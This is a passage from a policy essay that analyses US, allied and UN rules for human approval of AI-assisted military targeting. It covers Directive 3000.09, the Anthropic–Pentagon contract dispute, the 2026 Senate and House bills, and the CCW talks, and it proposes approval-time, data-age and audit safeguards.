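The bigger limit is that the directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". In the workshop strike, it would cover the guided bomb if that counted as semi-autonomous, but probably not the software that gave the man a score of 87. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category with having a human in the loop. The colonel's approval therefore helps place the strike in the least autonomous category, even though the software that shaped the approval probably falls outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence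 from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it was valid only for a limited period. A president can also order a rewrite at any time, as President Trump did on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that.

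The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up adoption, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A force could meet that definition by discovering a bad strike afterward and adjusting the software. The paragraph that makes commanders accountable sets out obligations concerning censorship, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. A foreign civilian whom the software misidentifies as a fighter has to rely on the general requirement that systems comply with applicable law.

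### Allied texts

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) covers military AI in general, including decision support. It asks endorsing states to ensure that their personnel use AI with "appropriate care", and to train those who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. This training is unusually relevant to an officer who approves AI-assisted strikes, but the declaration isn't binding and sets no test for whether the training worked.

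Britain's rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for AI whose workings people can trace.

States have a sensible reason to write "appropriate" so often, because their rules must cover very different situations. A ship's crew with a missile 60 seconds away doesn't have the time that a planning staff has to consider a building that has stood in the same place for 30 years, and a rule precise enough for one would be absurd for the other. But an approver can't tell from the word whether three minutes is enough, and a prosecutor would later find it harder to show that the approver neglected a definite duty. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares the wording that Australia's partners use and ends with five draft procedures for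 individual units, because formal doctrine has yet to supply them.

### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also set limits through its contract. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

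Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run weapons with no human involved. The government's case is about who decides. It holds that a company able to withhold a tool during a war can veto operations that elected leaders ordered and that may be legal. Shoker and Dorsey also see the central issue as who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on these machines.

Both arguments have merit. A developer usually knows better than a general where its model fails, but it has no special authority over which wars or targets are acceptable, and the limits it sets can change with its management. The law of armed conflict places the duties on the state and its forces, so it makes sense for the state to set the limits, provided that it goes beyond promising to use the model lawfully, which the law already requires.

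The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. In it, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The dispute had little to do with strikes that a human approves, because neither of the safeguards Anthropic wanted to keep covered decision support. Such strikes also didn't depend on a single supplier. In a sworn declaration filed in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

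A contract could still help approvers without giving the supplier a veto. For instance, it could require the supplier to measure its software's error rate in each new area and report it to the approvers.

### The bills in Congress

Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills in May and June 2026 to unease about these policy changes. Their sponsors disagree about a lot, but they nearly all rely on a human with ultimate authority as the main safeguard. Several of the provisions bear directly on approval:

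- Senator Adam Schiff's bill requires a designated commander who is accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". Under the second option, one officer could answer for a list of eighty names without having considered each one.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), sends uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for additional review. This would help with a score near the threshold. It would help less with a confident error, such as a school that a database has labeled as a naval building for years.
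- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill lets the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, if the system makes no more errors than a trained human operator.

Slotkin's test is one of the few that someone could pass or fail. But it doesn't measure the total number of mistakes, which also depends on how many targets the software proposes. Just Security reports that the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war were about ten times as many as the military could have processed before Maven.

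The Senate Armed Services Committee combined much of this in its version of the annual defense policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces one of the bill's central ideas to Senator Mark Kelly. For autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, the bill requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It defines this as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, to ensure that it is lawful, and to understand the weapon's operational context.

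That definition fits a person watching a weapon better than a person reading a file. The colonel can terminate the strike by refusing it, but whether he has grounds to refuse depends on understanding the evidence about the man, which differs from understanding the context in which the weapon operates. Two other provisions are more useful to him. One would require personnel to train in questioning and overriding the software's output, and the other would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text still doesn't describe what the required human judgment would look like.

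The Senate committee also wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might not be able to do this testing even if the bill passes.

The House committee's version, which has the clearest scope, would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and weapon selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). But the House version would leave the Pentagon to write most of the rules, including those on human intervention and on tracing how a decision was made. The Senate text is more specific.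 The two chambers have to negotiate a compromise, which Congress usually votes on in December or January.

According to Just Security, the proposals in both chambers leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs before human involvement works as a safeguard. The Senate bills also don't systematically require anyone to assess the risk to civilians from a particular AI system before forces use it.

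### The weapons-convention talks

Diplomats have negotiated over human control for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and mines. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they do not cover a strike that the colonel has approved. They still matter here because a court or a military lawyer may borrow their wording on human judgment, which is the most closely negotiated that exists.

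An expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on wording whose key phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft from November 2024 would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that lacked it. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that by January 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move bears on whether attackers already owe a duty of human judgment, which lawyers dispute, or would owe it only under a new agreement.

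Other parts of the draft mostly restated the law. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and required states to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its accountability section was more useful to someone investigating an approval. In its statement *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a sentence recognizing that responsibility can't pass to machines. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition also welcomed measures to give users a working understanding of their systems.

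The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a preparatory meeting the following week. At that meeting, In den Bosch said that the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon.

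Their positions on a treaty were further apart:

| Party | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms rather than immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating a binding protocol now |
| China | Continue developing rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
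| ICRC | Binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

Russia's delegate argued partly on humanitarian grounds, saying that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians and that nobody had given convincing reasons for preventive restrictions. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing and that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By the November conference, the coalition listed 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

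The ICRC makes the most concrete proposal. Its working paper for the final expert session recommends banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, but the white pickup becomes a military objective only through its use. Under these rules, an army couldn't send a drone to find and attack either the pickup or the man on its own. The law on distinction explains why, since a sensor can recognize a tank but can't tell a rocket crew's mechanic from a cousin with a borrowed phone. The colonel's software has the same limitation, but the ICRC's two rules wouldn't apply to it.

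The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Because any single state can block a decision, the parties settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument by the end of 2028. The legal news service JURIST reports that they put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the outcome by saying that "diplomats are very slow" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

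Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could encourage nominal human approval in the use of decision-support systems. If the treaty applies only to systems that attack without human intervention, a force can stay outside it by adding a person who presses a button. States could avoid this by defining intervention in terms of what the person knows and has time to consider, or by adopting separate rules for target recommendations. The United Nations has separate talks on military AI more broadly, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its June briefing. Guyot and Moyes think such international discussions have so far been too permissive and risk validating a slide into more automated violence.

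### The American and Chinese statements

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

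Both governments' wish to be seen supporting the principle has some value. But "involved" is a weaker standard for approvers than anything in the American directive, since it would cover even the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name.

### Proposals for the approval itself

The texts compare as follows on the points that matter to an approver.

| Text | Binding? | Covers decision support? | What it requires around an approval |
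|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | On US forces, as policy | Not software that isn't a weapon system | Tested weapons, training and "appropriate care" |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Training on limits and automation bias |
| Senate committee bill | If enacted | Yes, when used in targeting | Training to override, and records of target selection |
| House committee bill | If enacted | Yes, explicitly | Rules that the Pentagon would write |
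| Expert group's elements (2026) | No | No | Control and human judgment |

A rule could instead set a minimum time and a minimum set of facts for each approval. Just Security cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. If each approval took at least 30 minutes, that pace would require about 213 hours of review a day, or 22 officers working ten-hour shifts. Commanders could have kept up the campaign under such a limit, but they would have had to assign people to the task. A minimum time doesn't ensure a careful review, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and the team in Kabul watched an innocent man for eight hours. Requiring certain facts would probably help more. These could include the strongest evidence that the person is a civilian, the age of each piece of data, and the software's measured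 error rate in that area.

Every army formally gives approvers the power to refuse a strike, but that power means little if refusing takes a written justification and approving takes only a click. The Senate committee's training requirement would help an officer recognize when to refuse, and requiring the same paperwork for both decisions would remove a reason not to refuse. A force could then check how often its approvers refuse, since a very long run of approvals would suggest that they are missing mistakes.

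The bills come closest to meeting investigators' needs in their rules on records. Kelly's bill requires the Pentagon to keep records relating to targeting decisions, and the Senate committee's text covers the software's data and logic. Those records would show why the man scored 87, but not what the colonel opened or for how long, which an investigator would also need to know. Just Security also finds that the bills give little guidance on which information to preserve.

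The Minab case suggests a need to check the age of targeting data. The alerts there could apparently be bypassed in bulk, so a better system would withhold a target's coordinates until a named person had confirmed that the information was still correct. The age limit would have to vary by type of data, because a ten-year-old record of a runway is probably still good, while a month-old record of who carries a phone may not be. Commanders would need a way to override the check in an emergency. If each override applied to one target and required a written reason, nobody could dismiss 600 warnings with a single order. The June memorandum would allow such a check, since it stops companies from disabling systems but leaves the military free to build in its own locks.

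Audits could catch errors that all of these miss. An auditor could draw 300 targets at random from the 17,000 and have new analysts check them against sources the original analysts didn't use. If 1 percent of the 17,000, or 170 targets, were wrong, the audit would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors in the sample. At two hours per target, the work would take 600 hours.

Guyot and Moyes would go much further and halt AI target recommendations until international rules exist. They want those rules to bar AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions and to require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. The argument for a halt is that the other proposals all rely on armed forces to police themselves. A halt would also put pressure on states that are content to keep talking.

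A halt on software that recommends targets would be hard to define, because software that filters drone video also makes a kind of recommendation when it chooses what to show an analyst first. A halt on all such tools would also remove those that could flag a school on a target list. A ban on using AI as the "primary basis" for a strike could prove as easy to satisfy as the Israeli military's rule against relying solely on Lavender. A halt only on software that ranks people by their likeness to known fighters would be easier to define and would cover the use with the weakest evidence behind it.

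### Speed and secrecy

Military critics object that checks of this kind suit only slower wars. David Deptula, a retired American general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China. In a war on that scale, a side that takes 30 minutes per target might lose its launchers before using them. The White House says America's competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight, so restraint could be one-sided. William Bender, another retired general, supports congressional oversight but expects lawmakers will struggle to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

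The objection is strong for incoming missiles and for launchers that are about to fire or move, but weak for most buildings, as at Minab. Most of the proposals could make that distinction by listing a few emergencies in which the approver may act first and explain later. Officers might then treat every target as an emergency, so the force would have to count how often they used the exception.

Speed also creates military risks. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into killing American troops or civilians in a host country, hoping that the host would then close its bases to US forces. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. Clark argues that planning staffs are slow partly because people with different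 expertise check one another, and that software that replaces them may weigh the same factors without anyone being able to see how.

The objection about secrecy is harder to answer from outside. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If an armed group learned that changing SIM cards raised a person's score, its members would stop changing them, while the software would still flag civilians who didn't know to stop.

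That justifies hiding the features and the threshold, but it is a poor reason to hide how long approvers spend on a file, how many proposals they reject, or how many strikes turned out to be mistakes, because an enemy could do little with those numbers. If even those numbers are sensitive, inspectors with security clearances could review them and report privately to a legislature. Gillibrand's bill already allows some secrecy by letting the Pentagon delay notifying Congress about certain high-consequence uses when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.
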